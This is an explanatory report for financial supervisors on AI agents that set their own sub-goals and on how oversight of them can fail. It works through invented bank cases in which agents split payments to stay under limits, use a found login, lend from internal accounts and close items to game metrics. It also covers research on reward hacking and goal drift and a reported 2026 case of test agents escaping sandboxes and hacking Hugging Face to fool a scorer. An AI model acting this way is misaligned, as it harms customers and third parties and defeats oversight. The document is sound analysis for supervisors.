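# Loss of control over AI agents that choose their own sub-goals, and what financial and other supervisors should watch for

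## AI agents, their sub-goals and the meaning of loss of control

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with limited human direction. The tools can be anything that software can operate, such as a database, a web browser, an e-mail account or a payment system. A person sets the goal, and the agent works out most of the steps. The intermediate aims it sets itself are its sub-goals. Most of these are routine and useful, but occasionally one is something the operator did not foresee or would have forbidden, and the agent may take irreversible actions before anyone notices. Loss of control is a state in which the people responsible for an AI system cannot direct, correct or stop it in time to prevent harm.

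Banks, insurers and trading firms have begun to use AI agents, so these agents now concern supervisors, the public authorities that oversee firms and markets. Prudential supervisors check that individual firms remain able to pay what they owe, and conduct supervisors check how firms treat customers and behave in markets. System-wide supervisors, often central banks, look for risks that arise across many firms, such as herding, where many market participants act the same way at the same time and magnify price moves. The person inside a firm who approves, monitors or overrides an agent is called its overseer, which is a separate role from the supervisor's.

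### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. The model cannot act on a bank account by itself. Ordinary software turns it into an agent by giving it a goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with a plan and a request, such as to look up a payment. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the record. The model then uses the updated record to produce its next reply, in which it may keep or change the plan. This cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished, the software reaches a limit on time or cost, or a person steps in.

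How reliably a rule holds depends on where in this arrangement the firm puts it. If the surrounding software blocks any payment above £50, the limit holds whatever the model outputs. If the firm only writes "do not pay more than £50" into the instructions, the rule is just more text in the record, and the model may fail to follow it.

A chatbot can run on the same model as an agent, but a person decides whether to act on its answers. An agent that gets an account number wrong sends money to the wrong account, while a chatbot that makes the same mistake only gives the customer a wrong answer. In *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, Sarah Breeden (2026) gives a rough timeline of the change. Systems created content on request around the start of the decade, systems trained to reason through requests followed from late 2024, and systems now chain actions together on their own.

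Trading firms have long let software act without asking, but an AI agent can also choose its own steps. A fixed trading algorithm might follow the rule "sell 1,000 shares a minute, and stop if the price falls by 2%". It acts faster than any person and can do serious damage, but its developers chose the conditions and responses beforehand, and a reviewer can read them. An agent instructed to sell the same holding at a good price before the close might split the order, read the news first, or buy some protection in another market. Nobody wrote those steps down, so nobody could review them. The distinction is not always clear, because some trading programs adjust their own settings from data, and some agents follow such strict scripts that they can barely be called agents.

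### Goal, sub-goal, strategy, autonomy and authority

A hypothetical example shows how these terms differ. A bank gives an agent the goal of settling, by six o'clock, the day's complaints from customers whom shops have charged twice. The agent may read the card ledger, write to customers and shops, and pay refunds of up to £50 without asking anyone.

The agent has forty complaints to handle. In thirty-one, the ledger shows a clear double charge for a small sum, and the agent pays the refunds. In the other nine, the shop's record is missing, so the agent adopts the sub-goal of obtaining the records. It writes to the shops, and their replies settle six more cases. At half past five, three complaints remain, each about a charge of £120 and none supported by a record. The agent pays each of these three customers in three payments of £40, and the queue is empty by six.

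Every payment stayed under the limit, so a control that checked payments one at a time would have passed them all. The problem was the agent's strategy, the overall way it combined sub-goals and actions to reach its goal.

Autonomy is how much an agent decides and does without a person's approval. The bank gave this agent a fair amount. Authority is what the bank has permitted the agent to do, and which data, money and systems it may use. The agent may be able to reach much more than that. For example, if the login for the refund system also opens the file of customers' home addresses, the agent can reach that file but has no authority to use it.

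An agent can work alone all day with very little authority. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a June consultation draft from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, describes a large bank's agent that looks for new patterns of fraud around the clock and drafts rules to catch them. The agent has no authority to change any control itself, and the bank's fraud analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. It has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and, according to the draft, has helped cut fraud losses by more than 20% in half a year.

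In the final version of its guidance, published in October, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) warns that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, "especially if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts" (quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation*, 2026).

### Degrees of loss of control

Suppose the overseer at the invented bank spots the split refunds that same evening, recovers the £360 and sets a limit per customer. This is a brief, reversible excess, at the mild end of the scale. For a few hours, the agent was acting against the bank's intention and nobody at the bank knew, which remains true even if some people would just call it an error.

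Suppose nobody checks for two months. Fraudsters discover that the bank pays £120 complaints without paperwork, and they file thousands. The bank has a kill switch, a mechanism people use to halt or restrict one system or one firm's systems. It works when somebody finally uses it, but the money is already gone. A firm can keep the power to stop an agent throughout and still lose control in the sense that matters to its customers, because the harm happened before anyone noticed.

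In the most severe case, people can no longer correct the system. The stop command has no effect, or the agent has started copies of itself on machines outside the bank, or it has altered the logs its overseer relies on. Dependence on an agent can lead to a similar result in a more ordinary way. CSET's *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a study from a research centre at Georgetown University, warns of skill fade and dependency among users of highly capable agents. If the bank has let go of everyone who knew how to settle complaints by hand, it may not dare to switch the agent off, even though it could in principle.

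Misuse is separate from loss of control. If a clerk tells an agent to pay refunds into the clerk's own account and it does, the agent is following a person's instructions.

Scientists and financial authorities apply the idea at different points on this scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published in February, reserves "loss of control" for the extreme end, meaning AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The FSB draft has no glossary entry for the term, but it describes agents that depart from a firm's intentions or its risk appetite (the kind and amount of risk the firm is willing to take) "without staff being aware or able to intervene in a timely manner". This operational sense is narrower in scope, since it concerns one firm and its own systems, but its threshold is far lower. If a bank could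 not stop a faulty payment agent for twenty minutes, that would count as loss of control in the operational sense but fall far short of the Safety Report's definition.

The two definitions can give opposite answers about the same event. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company took about a week after the attack to discover that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them. OpenAI had lost control by the operational standard but not by the Safety Report's, because there was a way to regain control and OpenAI took it. So when a firm or a minister says that no loss of control has occurred, it is worth asking which definition they are using.

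Supervisors will mostly need the operational sense, since they can examine whether a firm would notice a problem and could act in time. The stricter definition is also useful to them, because a firm has to set up ways to regain control before an agent can defeat them. Breeden applies the operational question to the whole financial system, asking whether it can "observe and contain" the behaviour of many firms' models. A kill switch in one bank does not contain the models at other firms. The nearest existing tool is the circuit breaker, which pauses or limits trading across a market when set conditions are met.

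### From the early research to the FSB's list of risks

Researchers raised most of these concerns before financial authorities did. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), by Alan Chan and colleagues, treats agency as a matter of degree. On their account, a system is more agentic when people specify less of how it should reach its goal, when it affects the world without a person in between, when its behaviour looks more directed at an objective, and when it plans further ahead. Later that year, OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Yonadav Shavit and colleagues, defined agentic systems as ones that can pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision, and argued that each party in an agent's life cycle should have agreed baseline responsibilities. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues,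 takes a firmer line. It objects above all to systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, because this creates the potential to override human control. It favours semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. That standard is weak because "some control" covers nearly everything a firm might build, including the refund agent above, but the paper rightly focuses on what still constrains an agent once it can write new tools for itself.

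The FSB draft applies this idea to financial guidance, warning that agents can "dynamically set or modify their objectives" as they learn from their surroundings. This could mean that the agent adds sub-goals under a goal that stays the same, as when the refund agent went looking for missing records. That happens in almost every task and is the reason to use an agent. It could also mean that the goal itself shifts, say from settling complaints correctly to emptying the queue. Either can happen without a change to the underlying model, because the plan and notes in the agent's record are enough to redirect what it does next. The draft does not separate the two meanings, and an outside observer may struggle to tell which is happening, because a shifted goal may produce the same actions as a poorly chosen sub-goal for quite some time.

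The draft lists seven kinds of risk from agents.

| Risk on the FSB's list | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | The agent does something illegal, unethical or outside its authority, and people find it difficult or impossible to reverse |
| Erroneous actions | The agent decides wrongly for want of information, through misalignment (it pursues something other than what its operator intended), or through reward hacking (it scores well on the measure of success without achieving what the measure stood for) |
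| Data breaches | An attacker exploits the agent, or the agent fails to recognise that data are sensitive |
| Disruption to connected systems | A faulty or compromised agent upsets the databases, interfaces and other agents it works with; several agents collude, or interact in ways nobody foresaw |
| Inadequate human oversight | The number of decisions outgrows what staff can watch in real time |
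| Data security and privacy | The agent's own actions expose or alter customer details, trade secrets or internal messages |
| Cyber and technology risks | Attackers plant false data in the agent's memory; agents find new ways around systems that detect intrusions |

The two entries on data overlap almost entirely, and inadequate oversight is more a condition that worsens the other six harms than a separate harm. The list is useful for identifying what could go wrong, but the draft gives no probabilities for any entry, so supervisors cannot use it to decide where to look first.

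Under "erroneous actions", the draft notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and can err in any of them. Even a low error rate per step can make an error likely over a long task. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a task of 100 steps will be free of error about 37% of the time (0.99^100), and a task of 300 steps about 5% of the time. Real agents do better than this when they catch and fix their own mistakes, and worse when an early mistake affects every later step.

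### How widely firms use agents, and how long a task agents can complete

The best available count comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which draws on a survey of 628 organisations across 151 jurisdictions. These included 203 fintechs (technology-based finance companies) and 149 traditional financial institutions; the rest were AI vendors and public authorities. Among the financial firms, 52% were actively adopting agentic AI, with 29% piloting it and 23% at the survey's two most advanced stages, "scaling" and "transforming". Adoption was higher among fintechs (57%) than among traditional institutions (45%).

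The survey ran between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Fintech News Switzerland, so it is already most of a year old. It gives a small fintech the same weight as a global bank. Partner organisations helped to circulate the questionnaire, and firms with an interest in AI were probably more willing to answer it. The larger limitation for supervisors is that "active adoption" does not show how much authority an agent has, since it covers both agents that draft meeting notes and agents that move customers' money.

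Other evidence suggests that the first sort is much more common. Four of the five leading uses of AI in the Cambridge survey were back-office functions. In trading, Breeden reports that firms mostly confine autonomous AI to lower-risk work such as research, though she says this could change quickly. The FSB draft found little evidence of generative AI trading fully on its own, but it did find firms exploring agents that scan the news, generate signals and prepare the instructions for a trade, leaving only the execution to a person. In the Cambridge survey, 60% of traditional institutions named loss of human oversight among the leading risks, compared with 42% of the regulators.

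AI agents' capabilities have grown faster than the autonomy firms give them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The model may finish much sooner. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), this "50% time horizon" was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

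Breeden puts the doubling time of this measure at roughly seven months in 2019 and around four months by 2024. Her second number is based on January figures that vary by six weeks depending on the starting year: 131 days if the count starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. In March, METR made a correction that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR also considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the Mythos figure is only a lower bound.

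The 50% success rate is the bigger problem for a bank. A payment agent that fails half the time is useless, and the same model's time horizon is much shorter at the success rate a bank would require. METR's tasks also have results that can be scored, whereas the refund agent's empty queue looked like success even though the agent had made nine payments that the bank had no grounds to make.

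## How an agent's own sub-goals lead outside its instructions

The refund agent kept every payment under its limit but reached its goal in a way the bank would have forbidden. Agents can produce such results in several ways, and a control that blocks one may not block another. A more complex invented example helps distinguish these ways.

A bank tells an agent to "clear the backlog of failed payments by 5 pm". At 9 am the backlog holds 600 outgoing customer payments. Of these, 380 failed because the receiving bank's system did not respond in time, 120 have wrong account details, and 70 come from customers without enough money in their accounts. Sanctions screening, which checks payees against lists of people and firms the bank may not pay, has stopped the remaining 30. The agent can read the queue, write to customers, resend up to 100 payments an hour and close items. Under its two written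 rules, only the compliance team may release a payment that screening has stopped, and only the customer may change a payee's account details.

Part of the tree of possible sub-goals looks like this:

- Resend the payments that timed out
  - on the usual route, which allows recalls until the evening: authorised
  - on an instant route, which allows no recalls: never considered
- Correct the wrong account details
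  - ask the customers: authorised
  - copy the details from an older payment to the same name: forbidden
- Deal with the customers who lack money
  - ask them to top up their accounts: authorised
  - advance the money from one of the bank's own accounts: never considered
- Deal with the payments that screening has stopped
  - pass them to the compliance team: authorised
  - release them: forbidden
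- Make the whole job easier
  - close items without paying them: never considered
  - obtain a login with wider rights: never considered
  - hold back today's new payments until the backlog is gone: never considered

The bank forbade two branches, probably because both have caused trouble before. Its instructions do not mention five others, and its managers might well agree to one or two of those on a quiet day.

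### A goal that leaves out a constraint

By four o'clock most of the 70 customers without enough money have not replied. The agent's login also gives it access to the suspense account, an internal account where the bank holds money it has not yet allocated. The agent advances the missing sums from there and sends the payments. Every payee receives the right amount, and the queue falls by 70. The next morning a shortfall appears in an account that nobody connects with failed payments, and the bank has in effect made 70 loans without a credit check. Nobody had written an instruction against lending the bank's money, since no clerk would have needed one.

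Written rules do help with this. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) ran seven models through simulated office sessions that ended in a request that would break a company rule or a general safety norm if the agent simply carried it out. One rule capped purchases at $100, and another banned e-mail to outsiders. The models took the prohibited action in 47% of runs when the instructions never mentioned the rule, but in none of 189 runs when the rule was visible to them.

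An older worry is that an agent might pursue a badly worded goal however much it harms people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to speed up the trials. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, put this case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already well behind the best, and it refused on the obvious moral grounds. This is reassuring about harms this plain, though a model's answer in a chat is weak evidence of what it does as an agent. It is less reassuring about the suspense account, because general moral knowledge does not include one bank's internal rules on who may draw on which account.

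### Reward hacking

Suppose the bank judges the agent by the number of open items. At ten to five, 40 are left, and the agent closes them all with the note "resolved, customer to resubmit". The customers learn that their rent wasn't paid only when their landlords complain.

In the suspense account case, the payments at least arrived. Here the agent had a perfect score at five o'clock, but the people waiting for money got nothing, and complaints followed a few days later. A bank that looks only at the score will probably reward the behaviour by giving the agent more to do.

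Thorstad collects small laboratory cases. Designers rewarded one agent for seeing fewer dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, they wanted a system to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's top. The system stood the red block on end and let it fall. In both cases, the designers rewarded something easy to measure during training, and the system learned to produce that.

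A system can also learn the wrong goal from a sensible reward, which is called goal misgeneralisation. An agent trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue the keys as well, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that we can learn much from such cases about modern language models, any of which can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. That doubt is fair about toy systems, but a model may be able to state the right goal and still not act on it.

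A bank's agent can go outside its instructions because of the measure the bank set for it or because of habits the model acquired in training. The bank can change the measure the same day, for example from "open items" to "payments that reached the right account", but it can do very little about the training.

### Access, money and time

Sending 380 payments at the limit of 100 an hour takes nearly four hours. The agent finds a login in a shared folder for a maintenance account that has no hourly limit, and uses that instead. The payments go out correctly and early. Nothing in the queue looks odd, and the only trace is a burst of activity under the maintenance account's name. Advancing money from the suspense account and holding back new payments are similar shortcuts, since more access, money or time makes nearly every job easier.

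That observation underlies a well-known argument about AI, which *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) credits to Omohundro (2007, 2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012). Whatever its final goal, an agent will do better if it keeps running, keeps that goal unchanged, becomes more capable and gains resources. Agents with very different goals should therefore favour the same intermediate aims, a tendency usually called instrumental convergence. In Bostrom's version, these aims are useful "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

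In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems about a part of this, which Thorstad sets out. Their model has a finite number of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward R for each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. V* is the total an agent can earn from a state if it plans perfectly. The power of a state s is then an average, over the reward functions the agent might have, of how well it can do from there:

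Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. The first theorem is that if the futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of those open from another, the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions. "Most" here means that when any set of rewards is rearranged among the states in every possible way, at least as many arrangements favour the state with more options as favour the other. A second theorem extends this to actions, showing that those which keep more options open tend to be optimal.

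A small example shows why an agent often earns more by carrying on than by switching off. The agent can either switch off for good or carry on and settle in one of two other states. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three end states in six different orders. Switching off earns the highest reward in two of the orders, and carrying on can earn it in the other four. If the agent could settle in any of nine other states instead of two, carrying on would be best in nine-tenths of the possible orders.

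The theorem depends heavily on assuming that the agent plans perfectly, that being off is a single state that leads nowhere, and that every reshuffling of the rewards counts equally, although developers do not choose goals by shuffling rewards. The 2021 paper only conjectures that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on reshuffled ones. He also changes the model so that the off state becomes a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. By the same theorem, most agents would then choose this off state. Either the danger is easy to design away or counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. This seems to me his most damaging point.

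Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, disputes Bostrom's step from the claim that some things are useful for most goals to the claim that agents will probably pursue them. Being a billionaire would help most people with most of their aims, yet few try to become one, because trying takes time and usually fails. Whether it makes sense to pursue something depends on what it takes to get it as well as how useful it would be. An agent whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources or improve itself first, since that would delay the milk.

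Gallow then tests the claim formally, using an agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, so that it is no more likely to prefer one outcome than another. Given two actions, the agent is equally likely to favour either. Given three or more, it leans towards actions that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later. Gallow finds no general lean towards survival, self-improvement or resources. The result differs from Turner's partly because Gallow lets the agent care about how an outcome comes about, so it may dislike the steps that lead to it. Even the finding on preserving desires is in dispute. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

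*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses random goals to represent ignorance of what an agent wants, and counts an aim as convergent if an agent with randomly generated final goals would more likely than not pursue it. A bank knows its agent's goal because it wrote the goal itself. The agent also has a deadline, which makes long detours pointless. But weighing effort against benefit also predicts that agents will take short detours, and using a login found in a shared folder takes seconds and saves hours. A bank therefore has good reason to expect overreach wherever useful access is easy to get, but much weaker reason to expect an agent to resist being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that predicting such resistance requires substantial extra assumptions. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) likewise treats the instrumental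 convergence thesis as conditional, and holds that critics have raised the standard of evidence without removing the concern. Experiments on models are needed to establish how often agents behave this way.

### Drift over a long run

At ten o'clock the agent holds the day's new payments so that all capacity goes to the backlog. It plans to end the hold at noon. By then its record contains two hours of entries in which new payments wait, and it follows that pattern and keeps holding them. The backlog shrinks on schedule, but a second one grows in a queue not mentioned in the goal.

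Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents return to their main goal after pursuing a temporary one. The agents ran a simulated investment fund and were told to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held, but to pursue profit first until the fund reached a certain size. They then had to notice that it had reached that size, return to cutting emissions and sell the high-emission shares. The longer the profit phase lasted, the worse they did. GPT-4o mini drifted badly from the emissions goal after 16 rounds of trading, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models, kept to it almost entirely after 64.

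The agents failed more often by leaving things undone than by doing the wrong thing. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, put new money into the right shares but did not sell the old ones. A bank would find this kind of drift hard to spot, because failing to act adds no new entry to a log.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with an equally long stretch of filler, and drift mostly fell. When they replaced the agents' own earlier replies with gibberish, drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents drift more because they copy the pattern of their past behaviour than because of length alone. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and the team calls the evidence suggestive.

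Newer models drift less, but some still continue the drift of a model they take over from. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, reran the fund experiment with later models under messages that pressed them to abandon their goal, and found practically no drift over 30 rounds. When the same models took over from a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted, several continued in its direction, and only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the tests. Some of the others identified the right goal but still failed to sell the wrong shares, which is evidence against the view that a model's understanding of its goal will protect it.

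The wording of the instructions accounted for part of the failure. GPT-5-mini reliably reached the goal only when they stated that the budget included shares the fund already held. In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the standing instructions halfway through a run without announcing it, and Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal. These models are no longer the newest, and results differed considerably in a second setting, a simulated emergency room. Still, a bank that switches to a better model or edits an agent's instructions partway through a task should not assume that the change removes the influence of the agent's earlier work.

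### New tools, stored memory and hostile text

At noon the bank's technology team connects the agent to the instant payment route. Nobody changes the agent's goal or rules, but the bank wrote those rules for a slower route that allows recalls. The agent can now meet its deadline faster by using instant payments, which can't be recalled, and the first sign of trouble is a failed recall request.

An agent's memory can change its behavior even when nobody adds anything to that memory. A long run produces more text than a model can use well, so the surrounding software condenses the older part into a summary. *Slipstream* (2026) describes this as a routine step in long runs, which agent systems take well before the model runs out of space for text. The summary keeps the state of the task but can omit standing rules.

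Chen found that after a single round of summarising, the share of runs in which the agent broke the rule rose from zero to 30%. Where the summary had kept the rule, violations stayed at zero. Violations rose mostly for house rules such as the spending cap, where the increase was 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for norms that models tend to respect anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Two of the seven models hardly changed. Chen also used deliberately short summaries, and with a looser limit of 300 words the violation rate was 7%.

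A simple remedy, software that put the rule back after every summary, reduced violations in these tests to zero. So whether a rule is still in the model's context when the agent acts matters more than how the rule is worded. In the payments example, a summary may drop the rule about account details between nine and three.

Repeated summaries make this worse. In a simulation of 20 project decisions, *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) found that 91% survived one summary, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. Sensible defaults usually replaced the lost decisions, so the output still looked competent, and only someone who remembered the original decision would have noticed the change.

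Text from outside can redirect an agent too. When the agent emails customers to ask for their correct account details, a fraudster who has taken over a customer's mailbox can reply with a new account number, or with a paragraph that looks like an instruction from the bank. The model receives this reply as text in the same record as the bank's real instructions.

Text that an agent reads can lead it away from its instructions even if the text contains no order. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, had agents write code for a payment service under a rule to save time by skipping a repeated security check. Comments in the files argued for security. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth of twelve tasks it broke the rule in every run. Two other models mostly followed it. Pressure to favour speed over security had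 little effect in this setting, although one of those two models, Grok Code Fast 1, dropped a privacy rule in a separate test. An agent that abandons a written instruction because a comment sounds responsible can be manipulated by anyone able to write such a comment, even though many security officers would agree with GPT-5 mini's choice in this case.

### How small errors multiply

An agent can also depart from its instructions by mistake. If each step has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that all n steps succeed is p to the power n. In GFTN's *The Governance of Agentic AI and Frontier Models in Financial Services* (2026), a summary of a conference panel, Ian Phoenix of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority cites an example from the research firm Gartner in which three agents in a chain, each 80% accurate, are right together 52% of the time. The exact figure is 0.8 × 0.8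 × 0.8, or 51.2%. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 100-step task without error about 37% of the time. To raise that to 95%, it would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

Real steps are rarely independent. Say the agent corrects the 120 wrong account details and has a 1% chance of error on each. If the errors are independent, it gets all 120 right about 30% of the time, and on average 1.2 payments go to the wrong account. Now say that all 120 corrections depend on how the agent reads one rule, and that it misreads the rule on one day in 100. The average is still 1.2, but all 120 payments go to the wrong accounts on that one day and none do on the other 99. A short trial would very likely not include a day when the agent misreads the rule.

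An early mistake in a task can also lead to later ones. This affects how much damage follows, as with the models that took over a drifting fund and drifted further. It does not change the chance of a flawless run, because the first mistake has already ruled that out.

Self-correction can offset some of this risk. If an agent that gets 99% of steps right catches and repairs four in five of its errors, its success rate per step rises to 99.8%, and its chance of finishing 100 steps with no uncorrected error rises from 37% to 82%. But the agent needs some signal that it has made an error. It gets one when a payment to a nonexistent account is returned, but not when a payment goes to a stranger's account. If that payment went by the instant route, the agent could not reverse it even if it noticed the mistake.

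### When a departure becomes loss of control

If the agent copies account details from older payments, which is forbidden, sending the 120 payments takes 72 minutes at the usual route's rate of 100 an hour. An overseer who checks the queue every hour will find the problem while some payments are still unsent, and can recall those already sent before the evening. The bank therefore keeps control even though the agent has broken a rule.

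If the agent instead uses the maintenance login and the instant route, the same 120 payments go out in two minutes and cannot be reversed. The sub-goal is the same in both cases, but the agent's other shortcuts have cut the time in which anyone could intervene from hours to almost nothing.

The agent's reach determines how far the harm spreads in the meantime. If the maintenance login also covers the day's salary payments, a mistake about 120 payees can become a mistake about thousands. Late detection can remove the protection of a slow and reversible process, because a right to recall payments until the evening is no use if the first complaint arrives on Thursday. Several of the routes above are likely to be detected late, since a lost rule, a hold that nobody lifts and a closed item all leave the screen looking normal.

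Breeden considers it unlikely to be realistic for a person to approve every action an agent takes, though that is the obvious safeguard. At 100 payments an hour, an overseer would have 36 seconds to review each one.

### What it costs to forbid new strategies

A bank could instead forbid its agent from taking any action it has not listed, but it would then lose most of what it is paying for, because the agent would do little more than a script. The Financial Stability Board's June draft notes that institutions that don't use AI may be less able to monitor risks such as fraud.

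Some unlisted steps are plainly good. Suppose the agent notices that 310 of the 380 time-outs come from one receiving bank, whose system drops payments in the first few minutes of every hour. The agent sends those payments at twenty past the hour, and they go through. No one at the bank had thought of that, and if the change had failed, the payments would have stayed in the queue.

Other sub-goals are good ideas that the agent should not carry out by itself. Of the 120 payments with wrong details, 90 might be to customers of a lender that changed its account numbers after a merger and published a conversion table. Applying the table would fix all 90 in a minute, but it would break the rule that only the customer may change a payee's details. The agent can send the table and the list of payments to its overseer, who can decide whether the rule was meant for such cases.

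## Incidents in which agents exceeded their authority

Real agents have taken shortcuts similar to some of the payment agent's, such as using a login they happened to find. In the summer of 2026, two AI developers and a government institute disclosed that agents they were testing had acted against outside organisations without permission. The best documented case is the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

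### What OpenAI asked for and what it allowed

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a piece of secret data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions allowed it to use only one named flaw and warned that any other route would fail, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the most its models could do.

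The agents ran in sandboxes, computing environments that OpenAI had cut off from the internet and meant to keep separate from one another. They could still install software from an internal package store, a server that held approved programs. All of them used the same store, and this undid their isolation from both the internet and one another.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

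Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of them name a flaw that does not allow a break-in. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

### Two months of earlier signs

On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from linked files that it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the package store and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in the store to ask whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so the store became a message board. By 26 May, agents were using the store to reach the internet. A team inside OpenAI saw some of this around then.

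On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board and as a way into the wider network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. It continued until heavy traffic brought the store down late on 4 July. OpenAI then took the store offline, rebuilt it, withdrew the shared login from new work and blocked the route to administrator rights. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online, agents were on the internet again.

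Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI puts it more mildly, saying that with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The company adds that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered.

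The July repairs closed particular holes, but the agents had learned their habits in training. OpenAI later found that its training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the page had no function for setting one. The agent took full control of its machine, changed the time and received a positive reward. This sort of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. A bank that buys a model would not see this training history.

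### From a message board to Hugging Face

The new tests launched tens of thousands of agents. Late on 8 July, one of them set up a new message board in the rebuilt store. It had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked for ideas in its first message. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some acted as managers, assigning work and recruiting others for experiments. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

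On 10 July, an agent found logins that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential files. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on the servers. The agents got from one compromised machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They copied four private code repositories and some private data. They also took over a cloud machine belonging to an unconnected party and used it as a base.

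About 700 agents took part in the attack, at most a few per cent of those OpenAI had launched. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, METR found that more than 90% joined in. A bank that relied only on the overall percentage would badly underestimate the risk once its agents can communicate. But contact with other agents may not explain the whole difference, because agents with impossible tasks were also the most likely to look for help and find the board.

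OpenAI did not stop the attack. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, quit at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

### What the agents were after

METR concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In July, the obvious explanation had been that they wanted the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report in August also describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online.

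Within hours of the first messages, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But their written reasoning, which METR could read, shows that they expected the scorer to check the record of their work and reject any flag they had not obtained through the named flaw. They based this on the published paper on ExploitGym. Hundreds of them attacked a company to get round this check, which OpenAI had never built. By METR's account, the agents could have passed by handing in the calculated flags.

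METR used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. METR did not have time to check the classification closely, and the two motives overlap, since a record of another agent's attempt might also show how it was scored. The evidence suggests that METR and OpenAI differ in emphasis more than they flatly contradict each other.

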